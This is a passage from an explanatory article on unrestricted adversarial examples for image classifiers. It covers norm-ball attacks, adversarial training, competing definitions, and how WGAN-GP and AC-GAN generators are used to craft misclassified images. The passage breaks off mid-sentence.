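# Unrestricted adversarial examples made with generative adversarial networks

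## Adversarial examples, norm balls and generative adversarial networks

An unrestricted adversarial example is an image that people label correctly and an image classifier gets wrong, however far it lies from any existing image. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) illustrated the idea with a stop sign in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*. An attacker who wants a self-driving car to misread the sign can alter it with stickers or replace it with a new sign designed to be misread. The new sign may have a different font or a smaller size, as long as people still read it as "stop". Defences at the time guarded against small changes to existing images. Generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to produce new images resembling a training set, gave attackers a practical way to make the digital equivalent of the new sign.

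### Classifiers and norm balls

An image classifier is a function $f$ that takes an image, given as a list of pixel values, and returns one label from a fixed set. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 = 784 pixel values, each between 0 and 1.

Christian Szegedy and colleagues discovered that neural network classifiers fail on images that look almost the same as ones they get right. Given an image $x$, they could find a slightly different image $x'$ for which $f(x') \neq f(x)$. Such an $x'$ is an adversarial example in the traditional sense, and "slightly different" needs a measure. Two common ones are the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the $\ell_2$ norm, which is ordinary straight-line distance. For a change $\delta$ they are

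$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

The norm ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around $x$ is the set of all images $x'$ with $\|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon$. Its contents depend on the norm. An $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 0.1 lets an attacker shift all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by a tenth of the range, an $\ell_2$ distance of 2.8, but no pixel can go from black to white. An $\ell_2$ ball of radius 1 lets one pixel go from black to white if no other pixel changes.

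The ball also lets a researcher infer the label of $x'$. Counting $f(x')$ as an error requires knowing what $x'$ really shows, but nobody has labelled it. If the ball is small enough, $x'$ should have the same label as $x$, which is known. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, justified this by the precision of digital images. An 8-bit image discards everything below 1/255 of the range, so a classifier has no good reason to treat two images differently when every pixel differs by less than that.

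Experiments often use much larger radii. For MNIST, the same paper used $\varepsilon = 0.25$, arguing that each pixel is effectively either ink or no ink and that people read the altered digits without difficulty. This argument is weaker because it depends on how the altered digits look to people, and it fails as the radius grows. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, pointed out that an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey. They also judged that some of their $\ell_2$ examples at a radius of 4.5 could confuse a person. A small ball is therefore a substitute for human judgement, and an attacker who leaves it has to establish the true label in some other way.

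### Gradient attacks and access to the classifier

Most attacks inside a ball use the classifier's loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, a number that measures how badly a network with weights $\theta$ does on image $x$ with true label $y$. Training lowers the loss by changing the weights. An attacker raises it by changing the pixels. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced, does so in one step:

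$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel raises the loss, and FGSM moves every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$ in that direction. Small changes are enough because their effects add up across pixels: in a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$, the output shifts by $\varepsilon m n$, which grows with the number of pixels while the $\ell_\infty$ norm of the perturbation stays at $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 0.25$, one MNIST network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

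Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and, after each one, moves the image back to the nearest point of the ball if it has left it:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\text{ball}}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues ran 40 steps of size 0.01 from a random starting point inside a ball of radius 0.3.

Both methods need the gradient, and computing it exactly requires the network's weights. Song and colleagues assume white-box access, meaning that the attacker has full knowledge of the classifier. A black-box attacker has only limited access, such as the ability to submit images and read the classifier's answers. Such an attacker can train a substitute network, use its gradients to make adversarial images and submit those to the real classifier, because the same adversarial example often fools several networks.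 This attack is weaker than a white-box one. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, one defended network of Mądry and colleagues classified 50.0% of images correctly under a seven-step white-box PGD attack. It classified 64.2% correctly when the images were made by attacking an independently trained copy of the network.

### What the defences promise

Adversarial training puts attacked images into the training process. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation:

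$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\Big].$$

Here $S$ is the set of changes that the attacker may make, in their case an $\ell_\infty$ ball around zero. The maximisation is the attack, which finds the allowed change to each training image that increases the loss most. The minimisation is ordinary training on the changed images. If the trainer could solve the maximisation exactly and still drive the loss close to zero, no change in $S$ would fool the network on those images.

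PGD finds only local maxima of the loss, so the promise of robustness rests on experimental evidence, not proof. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They concluded that a gradient-based attacker is unlikely to do much better, though isolated points with higher loss might exist. Their MNIST network's accuracy was 98.8% on unaltered digits and 89.3% against the strongest white-box attack they tried at radius 0.3. Their CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell from 87.3% to 45.8% at a radius of 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale.

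*Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017) describes a certified defence, which computes a region containing every final-layer output that a change within the ball could produce. If the same class has the highest score everywhere in that region, this proves that no attack within the ball can change the prediction, even if the attacker knows every weight. The region is larger than the true set of outputs, so the method sometimes fails to certify a safe image, but it never certifies an unsafe one. Song and colleagues report that 94.2% of MNIST images are certified at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ for a network defended in this way, so an attack within the ball could succeed on at most 5.8%.

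Adversarial training and certified defences are designed to resist only changes within a chosen norm ball. The accuracy of the adversarially trained MNIST network drops sharply at radii just above 0.3, the value used in training. Certificates are more limited still, because each one covers only the neighbourhood of a particular image. A newly generated stop sign is not an altered copy of an existing image, so there is no original to centre a ball on. A defender could certify the new image itself, but this would show only that the classifier assigns the same label throughout the neighbourhood, and that label may be wrong.

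### How a GAN makes images

An attacker who no longer keeps images within a norm ball needs another source of images that people will recognise. In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) proposed training two networks against each other, and compared them to counterfeiters and the police.

The process starts with a latent code $z$, a vector of random numbers, usually drawn from a normal distribution. The generator $G$ turns $z$ into an image $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ receives both real training images and generated ones and, in the original version, outputs the probability that its input is real. Training alternates between the two. An update to the discriminator makes it better at telling real images from generated ones, and an update to the generator then makes its images harder to tell apart from real ones. The two networks play the game

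$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))].$$

The generator's loss does not depend directly on the training images. Goodfellow (2017) explains in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* that the generator learns about them only through the discriminator. This information reaches the generator through gradients, which can be computed because both networks are differentiable. Anyone with a trained generator can therefore also compute how a small change in $z$ would change the image it generates.

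The original game is hard to train. Early on, the discriminator rejects generated images with near certainty, the term $\log(1 - D(G(z)))$ flattens out, and the generator receives almost no gradient. Wasserstein GANs use a different measure of success, the Wasserstein distance. This is the least cost of turning one distribution into another, where the cost is the amount of probability moved times the distance it travels. Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, gave the version that Song and colleagues later used, known as WGAN-GP, for "gradient penalty". Its discriminator, which the Wasserstein literature calls a critic, outputs a score that can be any real number, and training minimises

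$$L_D = \mathbb{E}_{z}[D(G(z))] - \mathbb{E}_{x}[D(x)] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\hat{x}}\big[(\|\nabla_{\hat{x}} D(\hat{x})\|_2 - 1)^2\big].$$

The discriminator lowers $\mathbb{E}_z[D(G(z))]$, the average score of generated images. The average score of real images, $\mathbb{E}_x[D(x)]$, has a minus sign, so the discriminator raises it. If generated images average −2 and real ones average 3, these two terms sum to −2 − 3 = −5.

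On its own, that difference would be easy to inflate: the discriminator could double every score without getting any better at telling the images apart. The difference measures the Wasserstein distance only if the score never changes by more than one unit per unit of distance between images. The last term enforces this approximately. It takes a random point $\hat{x}$ on the straight line between a real image and a generated one, measures how steeply the score changes there, and penalises any departure from a slope of 1. The weight $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and Gulrajani and colleagues used $\lambda = 10$ throughout. The generator's loss is shorter:

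$$L_G = -\mathbb{E}_{z}[D(G(z))].$$

Minimising it raises the scores of generated images. By default the discriminator gets five updates for each update of the generator. (Song and colleagues' background formula has the discriminator maximise $L_D$. This is a sign error, which their formula for the class-conditioned version does not repeat.)

The main advantage of WGAN-GP over the standard loss is more stable training. Gulrajani and colleagues trained 200 randomly chosen network designs with each loss. They counted a run as a success if its images passed a threshold on the Inception score, an automatic measure of image quality. At a threshold of 5.0, 147 designs succeeded only with WGAN-GP, 42 with both and none only with the standard loss.

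### What a generator does not guarantee

*Generative Adversarial Nets* proves that a GAN can reproduce its training distribution exactly if its networks have unlimited capacity and its discriminator reaches its optimum at every step. Real generators do not match the distribution exactly, and the differences matter to an attacker.

A GAN can leave out some of what its training photographs contain. In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) used a network that labels every pixel with one of 336 object classes to compare the class totals in 10,000 generated scenes and 10,000 real ones. A GAN trained on photographs of churches produced too few people, cars and fences. It omitted large human figures entirely rather than rendering them blurred or distorted. Of the three GANs compared on bedrooms, WGAN-GP matched the real photographs least well. An attacker who searches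 a generator's output therefore covers only some of the images that people would accept, so a failed search is poor evidence that the classifier is safe.

Nor does every $z$ give a correct image. Khayatkhoei, Elgammal and Singh (2018), in *Disconnected Manifold Learning for Generative Adversarial Networks*, ask whether a picture of a bird can change continuously into a picture of a cat without ever passing through a picture of neither. Usually it cannot. But a generator is a continuous function, and the latent codes form one connected space, so any path from a "bird" code to a "cat" code passes through codes whose images are neither. Tanielian, Issenhuth and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Disconnected Manifolds*, put a number on the problem. Suppose that the real data fall into two equally common groups at least a distance $d$ apart, that the generator draws equally from both, and that its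 output moves by at most $K$ per unit change in $z$. Then the share $\alpha$ of generated images that fall within the real data satisfies

$$\alpha + \frac{d}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,K}\, e^{-\Phi^{-1}(\alpha/2)^2/2} \le 1,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With $d = K$ the bound works out at about 64%. With $d = K/10$ it is about 96%, so a generator whose output changes steeply can keep its bad images rare, though it cannot get rid of them. The bound tightens as the number of groups grows, and Tanielian and colleagues name MNIST digits as data that probably fit the assumption.

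The two shortfalls are connected because, as Khayatkhoei and colleagues observe, a generator can reduce the number of in-between images by dropping some groups, so better correctness may reduce coverage. Giving the generator a class label as a separate input helps, because it no longer has to cross from one digit to another as $z$ varies. But a single class can still have separate groups (sevens with a crossbar and sevens without), and the generator may not produce an image of the class it was given. This creates an ambiguity for an attacker that the norm ball had hidden. If the generator receives the label 4 and the classifier outputs 9, the classifier may be wrong, or the image may really look like a 9.

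## What counts as an unrestricted adversarial example

Song and colleagues use an oracle $o$, which represents human judgement, to decide whether the classifier or the generator has made the mistake. The oracle is a function that gives an image the correct one of $K$ possible labels. It is defined only on a subset $\mathcal{O}$ of the set $\mathcal{I}$ of all digital images, and $\mathcal{O}$ should contain the images that look realistic to people. The attacked classifier $f$ chooses among the same $K$ labels but accepts any image in $\mathcal{I}$, even television static.

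### Song and colleagues' two sets

Let $\mathcal{T} \subset \mathcal{O}$ be a set of test images. The perturbation-based adversarial examples are

$$\mathcal{A}_p = \{x \in \mathcal{O} \mid \exists x' \in \mathcal{T}:\ \|x - x'\| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ and } \ f(x') = o(x') = o(x) \neq f(x)\}.$$

In words, $x$ lies within $\varepsilon$ of a test image $x'$ that the classifier gets right. People give both images the same label, and the classifier gets $x$ wrong. The unrestricted adversarial examples are

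$$\mathcal{A}_u = \{x \in \mathcal{O} \mid o(x) \neq f(x)\}.$$

Every member of $\mathcal{A}_p$ is in $\mathcal{O}$ and satisfies $o(x) \neq f(x)$. These are the only conditions for membership in $\mathcal{A}_u$, so $\mathcal{A}_p$ is a subset of $\mathcal{A}_u$. The reverse does not hold, because a misclassified stop sign with a new design can be far from every test image.

The inclusion depends on the condition $o(x') = o(x)$, which attackers working inside a norm ball usually assume without checking. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested this assumption by searching the ball for MNIST images that people would label differently from the original. They counted a success when more than 70% of the people asked agreed on a new label. Their automated method succeeded on 21% of digits at an $\ell_\infty$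 radius of 0.3 and on 37% at 0.4, and changes made by hand succeeded on 88% at 0.4. They built these images to change the label, so the percentages do not describe a typical attacked image, but they do show that balls of a commonly used size contain images with a different true label. One classifier was certified at radius 0.4 on 87% of test digits, yet its predictions matched people's labels on only 12% of the handmade images.

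### Rival definitions

*Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (Dunn, Pouget and colleagues, 2019) keeps the formula for $\mathcal{A}_u$ but enlarges $\mathcal{O}$. Its oracle labels any image whose class is recognisable, even if the image is unrealistic. A crude drawing of a 7 that is clearly not a scanned digit therefore qualifies if the model classifies it as a 2.

Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *AT-GAN*, give the word "unrestricted" a different meaning. For a generator $G$ and a small constant $\varepsilon$, their unrestricted adversarial examples are the images $G(z^*)$ for which some other latent code $z$ satisfies

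$$\|z - z^*\|_p < \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad f(G(z^*)) \neq o(G(z^*)) = f(G(z)) = o(G(z)).$$

This is the definition of $\mathcal{A}_p$ with latent codes in place of pixels. Wang and colleagues attribute it to Song and colleagues, whose own definition doesn't mention a generator or a latent code. Wang and colleagues call their own images "non-constrained". A second generator $G^*$, trained to fool the classifier from any latent code, produces these images, which need only satisfy $o(G^*(z)) \neq f(G^*(z))$.

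Wang and colleagues also state that the perturbation-based set lies inside their unrestricted set, which in turn lies inside the non-constrained set. Neither inclusion follows from the definitions. A test digit with a little pixel noise can be a perturbation-based example, but $G$ may have no latent code that produces it. Similarly, $G^*$ may be unable to produce some images that $G$ can. Dunn and colleagues object to calling AT-GAN's examples unrestricted, because its training penalises $G^*$ for departing from the image that the original generator made from the same code. Under Song and colleagues' definition the penalty is irrelevant, because an AT-GAN image belongs to $\mathcal{A}_u$ whenever it looks realistic and people and the classifier disagree about it.

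The narrowest definition comes from Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, a framework for testing adversarial images on people. It starts from an original image $x$ that has exactly one correct label and that the classifier gets right. The attacker turns $x$ into $x'$ by a transformation that no pixel-space norm bound describes, such as recolouring a wall. The result must meet three conditions:

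- The label that people most often give to $x'$ is the one they most often give to $x$.
- The classifier gives $x'$ a different label.
- The average human rating of how modified $x'$ looks differs from the average for originals by at most a tolerance $\Delta$, which Fazlija and colleagues set at 0.2.

Altered images are compared with the dataset the originals came from, not with an ideal photograph, so they may be as grainy as the rest of that dataset. Fazlija and colleagues leave out images made from scratch "for simplicity", because two of their conditions need an original. Their definition therefore excludes the images that Song and colleagues introduced the term to describe. Whether an image meets their definition also depends on how the attacker made it, whereas membership in $\mathcal{A}_u$ depends only on the finished image.

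Each definition suits a different attacker. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) classify attackers by what they are free to submit. Someone trying to get a prohibited picture past an automatic filter needs viewers to recognise the content but does not need it to look natural, which matches Dunn and colleagues' definition. Someone trying to get past a face-recognition camera while guards are watching must also avoid suspicion, which is closer to Song and colleagues' requirement of realism. Gilmer and colleagues found no convincing case in which an attacker needs an image that people cannot tell from a particular original. *VENOM* (2025), an attack that generates images from text, still uses Song and colleagues' definition unchanged.

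### Hard cases

The table applies three of the definitions to images that test their limits.

| Image | Song and colleagues | Dunn and colleagues | Fazlija and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| New stop sign, made from scratch and misread | Yes | Yes | No |
| Unaltered test image that the classifier gets wrong | Yes | Yes | No |
| Misread digit with a stray line across it | Doubtful | Yes | Only if it does not look modified |
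| Digit halfway between a 4 and a 9 | No clear label | No clear label | No |
| Noise that the classifier calls a digit | No | No | No |
| Misread digit with a small GAN-made perturbation | Yes | Yes | No |
| Logo that a detector reports as a traffic sign | No | No | No |

Ordinary test errors belong to $\mathcal{A}_u$ because its definition does not require an attacker. Song and colleagues report that the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues is 98.4% accurate on unaltered digits, which means it gets about 160 of the 10,000 test digits wrong. Each of those with a clear label is an unrestricted adversarial example. Every imperfect classifier therefore has some, and the informative questions are how many there are and how easily an attacker can find them. Gilmer and colleagues prefer to define an adversarial example as an input that an attacker has designed to cause a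 mistake. They still take ordinary errors seriously as a means of attack. In what they call the test set attack, the adversary changes nothing and hopes that the classifier will fail on the image.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) argue in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* that adversarial images which remain typical of the data are generalisation errors, just as ordinary test errors are. If so, a very good generator mainly gives an attacker a faster way to find mistakes that more test data would eventually have exposed.

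The digit with a stray line comes from an experiment by Gilmer and colleagues on the same MNIST network. They drew lines at random angles across digits and needed a median of six queries to find an error. Changing only background pixels some distance from the pen strokes reduced the network's accuracy to zero. People can still read such digits, but few would mistake them for ordinary scans, so these attacks fit Dunn and colleagues' definition more clearly than Song and colleagues'.

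Ambiguous digits cause a different difficulty. The oracle returns one label for each image in its domain, but no single label is right for a shape that half of all readers call a 4 and half a 9. Song and colleagues approximate the oracle by a majority vote of five paid workers, so three matching votes are enough. All five agreed on only about half of the images, with some variation between datasets. Carelessness may explain some of the disagreement, but some of the counted successes may be ambiguous images. Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) use a stricter rule in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* and require their judges to be unanimous. Another option is to count only large errors. *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (2025) groups fine-grained labels under broader parent categories and counts a success only when the predicted label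 falls outside the parent. With "dog" as the parent, mistaking one breed for another would not count.

All three definitions exclude noise. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly mutates images and keeps those that the classifier scores highest. In fewer than 50 generations, it produced "fooling images" that looked nothing like digits but that an MNIST network classified as digits with at least 99.99% confidence. The network is wrong to be confident, but these images have no true digit label, so $o(x)$ has no value and the test $o(x) \neq f(x)$ does not apply. Tramèr and colleagues handle such inputs by giving the oracle an extra "garbage" label and requiring a robust classifier to agree with the oracle only on inputs that the oracle assigns to a real class.

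### GAN-made perturbations and false objects

An attacker can also use a GAN without leaving the norm ball. AdvGAN, which Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018) presented in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, has a generator that takes a real image $x$ instead of random numbers and outputs a perturbation $G(x)$. The adversarial image is $x + G(x)$. Training minimises a sum of three terms over the generator's weights:

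$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}} + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\max(0, \|G(x)\|_2 - c)\big].$$

The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is low when the attacked classifier outputs the target class, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}}$ is low when a discriminator classifies $x + G(x)$ as real. The last term penalises perturbations whose $\ell_2$ norm exceeds $c$. In the experiments, Xiao and colleagues also imposed $\ell_\infty$ bounds of 0.3 on MNIST and 8 on CIFAR-10. The main benefit is speed. Once trained, the generator makes 1,000 adversarial images in under a hundredth of a second, while an attack that optimises each image separately takes more than three hours.

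AdvGAN's successful images belong to $\mathcal{A}_p$, and therefore to $\mathcal{A}_u$, as long as people still see the original class. They are not evidence about attacks beyond the ball, and defences built for the ball work against them. For example, the adversarially trained MNIST network still classified 88.93% of AdvGAN's digits correctly. Song and colleagues' attack also uses a GAN, but it differs from AdvGAN because it has no original image.

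*Synthesizing Unrestricted False Positive Adversarial Objects Using Generative Models* (Kotuliak, Schönborn and Dan, 2020) uses the word "unrestricted" for images outside $\mathcal{A}_u$. Its attack makes object detectors, which find and label objects within a scene, report traffic signs that people do not see. The attack uses a GAN trained on company logos. It overlays a generated logo on a street scene and adjusts the latent code $z$ until the detector reports the chosen kind of sign with high confidence five times in a row. A second loss term keeps the mean and variance of the numbers in $z$ close to those of a standard normal distribution, because codes outside that distribution give unnatural logos. Kotuliak and colleagues report that the logos also fooled detectors other than the one they attacked, and that the attack worked in a physical test.

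To define these images they give the oracle two further labels, $\nu$ for a natural image of something else and $\phi$ for noise. They also narrow $\mathcal{O}$ to natural images of the $K$ classes. With $d$ for the detector, the false-positive examples are

$$\mathcal{A}_{fp} = \{x \in \mathcal{I} \setminus \mathcal{O} \mid o(x) = \nu \ \text{ and } \ d(x) \in \{1, \dots, K\}\}.$$

Calling these images errors makes sense because a detector can return no detections. A classifier that must choose among $K$ traffic signs, however, has no correct answer for a logo, so every logo would count as an adversarial example however good the classifier was.

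### The true label without a norm ball

The hard cases above came with true labels. An image made from scratch has no neighbouring test image to take its label from, a process Gilmer and colleagues call "label propagation". The obvious substitute is the source class, the label $y$ that the attacker gave to the generator. An ideal generator would produce every image in $\mathcal{O}$, and each image would belong to the requested class. An attacker could then list all unrestricted adversarial examples without human help by finding every pair $(z, y)$ with $f(G(z, y)) \neq y$.

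With a real generator, this shortcut fails more often on the images the attacker keeps than on generated images overall, because the attacker keeps only those on which $f$ and $y$ disagree. Suppose a generator draws the wrong class in 2% of 10,000 images, and the classifier labels those 200 correctly but errs on 2% of the other 9,800. The attacker collects 396 apparent successes, and about half of them are the generator's mistakes. Dunn and colleagues observed this effect with a generator they had not trained for attacks. People saw the source class in only 66% of its MNIST images that the classifier appeared to get wrong.

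Generated images match their intended class less often for some classes than for others. Song and colleagues generated 1,000 images for each source class against each of two certified classifiers, keeping only images that the classifier assigned to some other class. People saw a 1 in only 48.3% of the intended 1s for one classifier and 57.3% for the other, but they saw an 8 in more than 96% of the intended 8s for both. Song and colleagues count the remaining images as failures, which is stricter than their definition requires. If the generator draws a 7 instead of a 1 and the classifier calls it a 4, people and the classifier still disagree, so the image belongs to $\mathcal{A}_u$. If the classifier calls it a 7, the classifier is right, so the image is not adversarial. If people see no digit, the image is outside $\mathcal{O}$.

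Song and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect the classifier to be at fault more often than the generator. Consider a linear function with $m$ inputs and $n$ outputs, whose weights are independent random numbers of size at most $K$ (here a bound on the weights, not the number of classes). If each input changes by at most $\varepsilon$, then with probability $1 - \delta$ the average change per output is at most

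$$4\varepsilon K \sqrt{\frac{m(m \log 2 + \log \frac{1}{\delta})}{n}} + \varepsilon K m.$$

The bound rises with the number of inputs and falls with the number of outputs. A generator has few inputs and many outputs, while a classifier has many inputs and few outputs, so a small change in $z$ should change the generator's output less. This argument is suggestive at best, because the weights of trained networks are not independent and comparing two upper bounds does not establish which function changes more. A small average change in the pixels can also alter the class. Tramèr and colleagues show a 3 that becomes a 5 when 20 pixels change.

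A better measure of distance would not supply the missing label. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the oracle if every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. With such a distance, anyone could label every new image correctly by finding the nearest labelled one, so constructing it is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. Using a second classifier as the oracle does not work either, since fooling images show that classifiers can be confident about noise. Human labelling remains the only direct check on the true label. Stutz and colleagues instead define the true label as the class that is most probable given the image under the real data distribution. Nobody knows that distribution, so in practice they train a separate generator for each class and assume that it produces only images of that class.

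### Whether a limit on the latent code is a restriction

Song and colleagues' attack starts from a random latent code $z^0$ and includes a penalty for moving far from it:

$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \max\{|z_i - z_i^0| - \varepsilon,\, 0\}.$$

Here $m$ is the length of the latent code. Each number in the code can move by up to $\varepsilon$ without penalty, and beyond that the penalty grows in proportion to the extra distance. The limit is soft, so the search can exceed it if doing so lowers the other loss terms enough. The penalty is meant to keep the images varied, because without it the search might always end at the same image for a given class.

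Wang and colleagues regard this as an ordinary constraint, with the norm ball in latent space instead of pixel space. Work on defences partly supports this view. *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) passes a latent norm ball through a generator and treats the resulting images as the set available to an attacker. A hard latent limit can also imply a pixel limit. If a generator's output moves by at most $K$ per unit change in $z$, then codes within $r$ of $z^0$ give images within $Kr$ of the starting image, though $Kr$ may be so large that the pixel ball contains images of other classes.

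Fazlija and colleagues, by contrast, count attacks with a limit in latent space as unrestricted, because the limit keeps the image typical of the data but still lets the pixels change a great deal. Such attacks also count as unrestricted under Song and colleagues' definition, because $\mathcal{A}_u$ is a set of images and does not depend on the search method.

The disagreement is largely about who chooses the starting point. Song and colleagues draw a new starting code $z^0$ whenever a search fails, and the neighbourhoods of all possible starting codes together cover the whole latent space. Their limit therefore excludes no image that the generator can make. Stutz and colleagues instead start from the latent code of a given test image and let each of its numbers change by at most 0.3. Their attacker can reach only variations on that image, and a defender can train against these much as against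 perturbations within a norm ball.

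## How an auxiliary classifier lets a GAN draw a chosen class

The source class can serve as a provisional label only if the generator accepts a class as input. An ordinary GAN trained on MNIST turns each latent code into some digit, but no input specifies which one. An attacker who searched its latent codes for images classified as 8 would mostly find ordinary 8s. Dunn and colleagues note that their own attack also needs a class-conditional generator, because without one they would have no label to compare with the classifier's output and could not compute a loss that rewards misclassification.

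The simplest class-conditional GAN gives the label to both networks, so the discriminator receives each image together with the class it is supposed to show. *Conditional Image Synthesis with Auxiliary Classifier GANs* (Odena, Olah and Shlens, 2016) introduced the auxiliary-classifier GAN, or AC-GAN, which trains the discriminator to predict the label instead of giving it the label as input. Song and colleagues chose the AC-GAN for their attack because it reliably generates high-quality images of the requested class.

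### The losses

The generator takes a latent code $z$ and a class $y$ and outputs an image $G(z, y)$. The discriminator has two outputs: the probability that the image is real, and a probability $c(y \mid x)$ for each class. The part that produces the second output is the auxiliary classifier $c$. Training uses two quantities:

$$L_S = \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log P(\text{real} \mid x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z,y}[\log P(\text{generated} \mid G(z,y))],$$

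$$L_C = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}[\log c(y \mid x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z,y}[\log c(y \mid G(z,y))].$$

$L_S$ is high when the discriminator correctly separates real images from generated ones. $L_C$ is high when the auxiliary classifier gives real images their true labels and generated images the labels that the generator received. The discriminator and auxiliary classifier maximise $L_S + L_C$, and the generator maximises $L_C - L_S$. The generator is therefore trained to make images that the discriminator mistakes for real ones and that the auxiliary classifier assigns to the chosen class.

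Song and colleagues combine this design with WGAN-GP. With the signs of the original AC-GAN, the generator's loss is

$$L_G = -\mathbb{E}_{z,y}\big[D(G(z,y)) + \log c(y \mid G(z,y))\big].$$

Their paper has a minus sign between the two terms inside the bracket. As written, the formula would train the generator to make images that are hard to recognise as the requested class. The minus sign must be a misprint, since their generator usually draws the requested class.

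### One training step for a "3"

Suppose the generator receives a random $z$ and the label 3, and draws a digit whose left side is almost closed. The image passes through layers that the discriminator and the auxiliary classifier share. For ten classes, the last layer of Odena and colleagues' network has eleven outputs. A softmax function turns ten of them into class probabilities that sum to 1, and a sigmoid function turns the eleventh into the probability that the image is real. For this image, the network might give a probability of 0.2 that it is real, 0.6 that it is a 3 and 0.3 that it is an 8.

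The discriminator's update changes the shared layers to raise the log-probability that the image is generated, currently $\log 0.8$, and the log-probability that it is a 3, currently $\log 0.6$. The same update also uses real digits with their true labels.

The generator's update does not change the discriminator. For this image, the generator's objective is $\log 0.6 - \log 0.8 = -0.29$. Gradients flow from both outputs back through the discriminator to the pixels, and then to the generator's weights. The gradient from the class output pushes the generator to open the left side of the digit, and the gradient from the real-or-generated output pushes it toward strokes that look more like handwriting. If later updates bring the probability of a 3 to 0.8 and the probability that the image is real to 0.5, the objective rises to $\log 0.8 - \log 0.5 = 0.47$.

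One detail of the discriminator's update matters to an attacker. The auxiliary classifier trains on the generated image with the label 3 even if the image looks like an 8. *Conditional GANs with Auxiliary Discriminative Classifier* (2021) derives the classifier that this training favours. If $p$ is the distribution of real images and labels and $q$ the distribution of generated images and requested labels, it is

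$$c^*(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x, y) + q(x, y)}{p(x) + q(x)}.$$

When a shape is equally common among real and generated images, the requested labels affect the auxiliary classifier's training as much as the true labels do. The generator can therefore respond to a request for a 3 with an image that the classifier labels a 3 but a person would not. Song and colleagues' formula avoids this by training $c$ on real images only.

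### Three classifiers and two labels

In an attack with an AC-GAN, two classifiers and human judges each label the same image. The attacker controls the auxiliary classifier $c$, which helps to train the generator. The attacker's target is the classifier $f$, which plays no part in training an ordinary AC-GAN. The human judges, who stand in for the oracle $o$, decide what the image actually shows.

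A targeted attack also has two labels. The attacker gives the source class to the generator and wants $f$ to output the target class. The table shows some possible results when the source class is 3 and the target class is 8.

| Auxiliary classifier | Attacked classifier | People | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 3 | Successful targeted attack |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | Success only if the attack is untargeted |
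| 3 | 8 | 8 | No error by $f$: the generator drew the wrong digit |
| 8 | 8 | 3 | Successful attack that also fools $c$ |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | Failed attack |

The auxiliary classifier $c$ gives the same answer in the first and third rows, so it cannot replace the human judges. It can still help during a search, and Song and colleagues' attack loss has an optional term that rewards images which $c$ assigns to the source class. They hypothesise that $c$ is "relatively uncorrelated" with $f$. If the two networks made unrelated mistakes, an image that $f$ classified as an 8 and $c$ classified as a 3 would probably be a 3. But they learn from overlapping data, and adversarial examples often fool several networks at once. Where they share mistakes, the extra term steers the search away from images that people would accept, like the one in the fourth row.

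### The bias towards easy images

As a side effect, the generator can also lower its auxiliary loss by drawing fewer ambiguous digits than real writers do. Suppose real writers intend a certain shape as a 4 in 60% of cases and as a 9 in 40%. If the auxiliary classifier has learned these proportions, the shape has a loss of $-\log 0.6 = 0.51$ when the requested class is 4. A clear 4, to which the classifier gives a probability of 0.99, has a loss of only 0.01.

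Shu, Bui and Ermon, in *AC-GAN Learns a Biased Distribution*, describe the effect as a constraint. In their account, AC-GAN training brings the generated images as close as possible to the real ones, subject to

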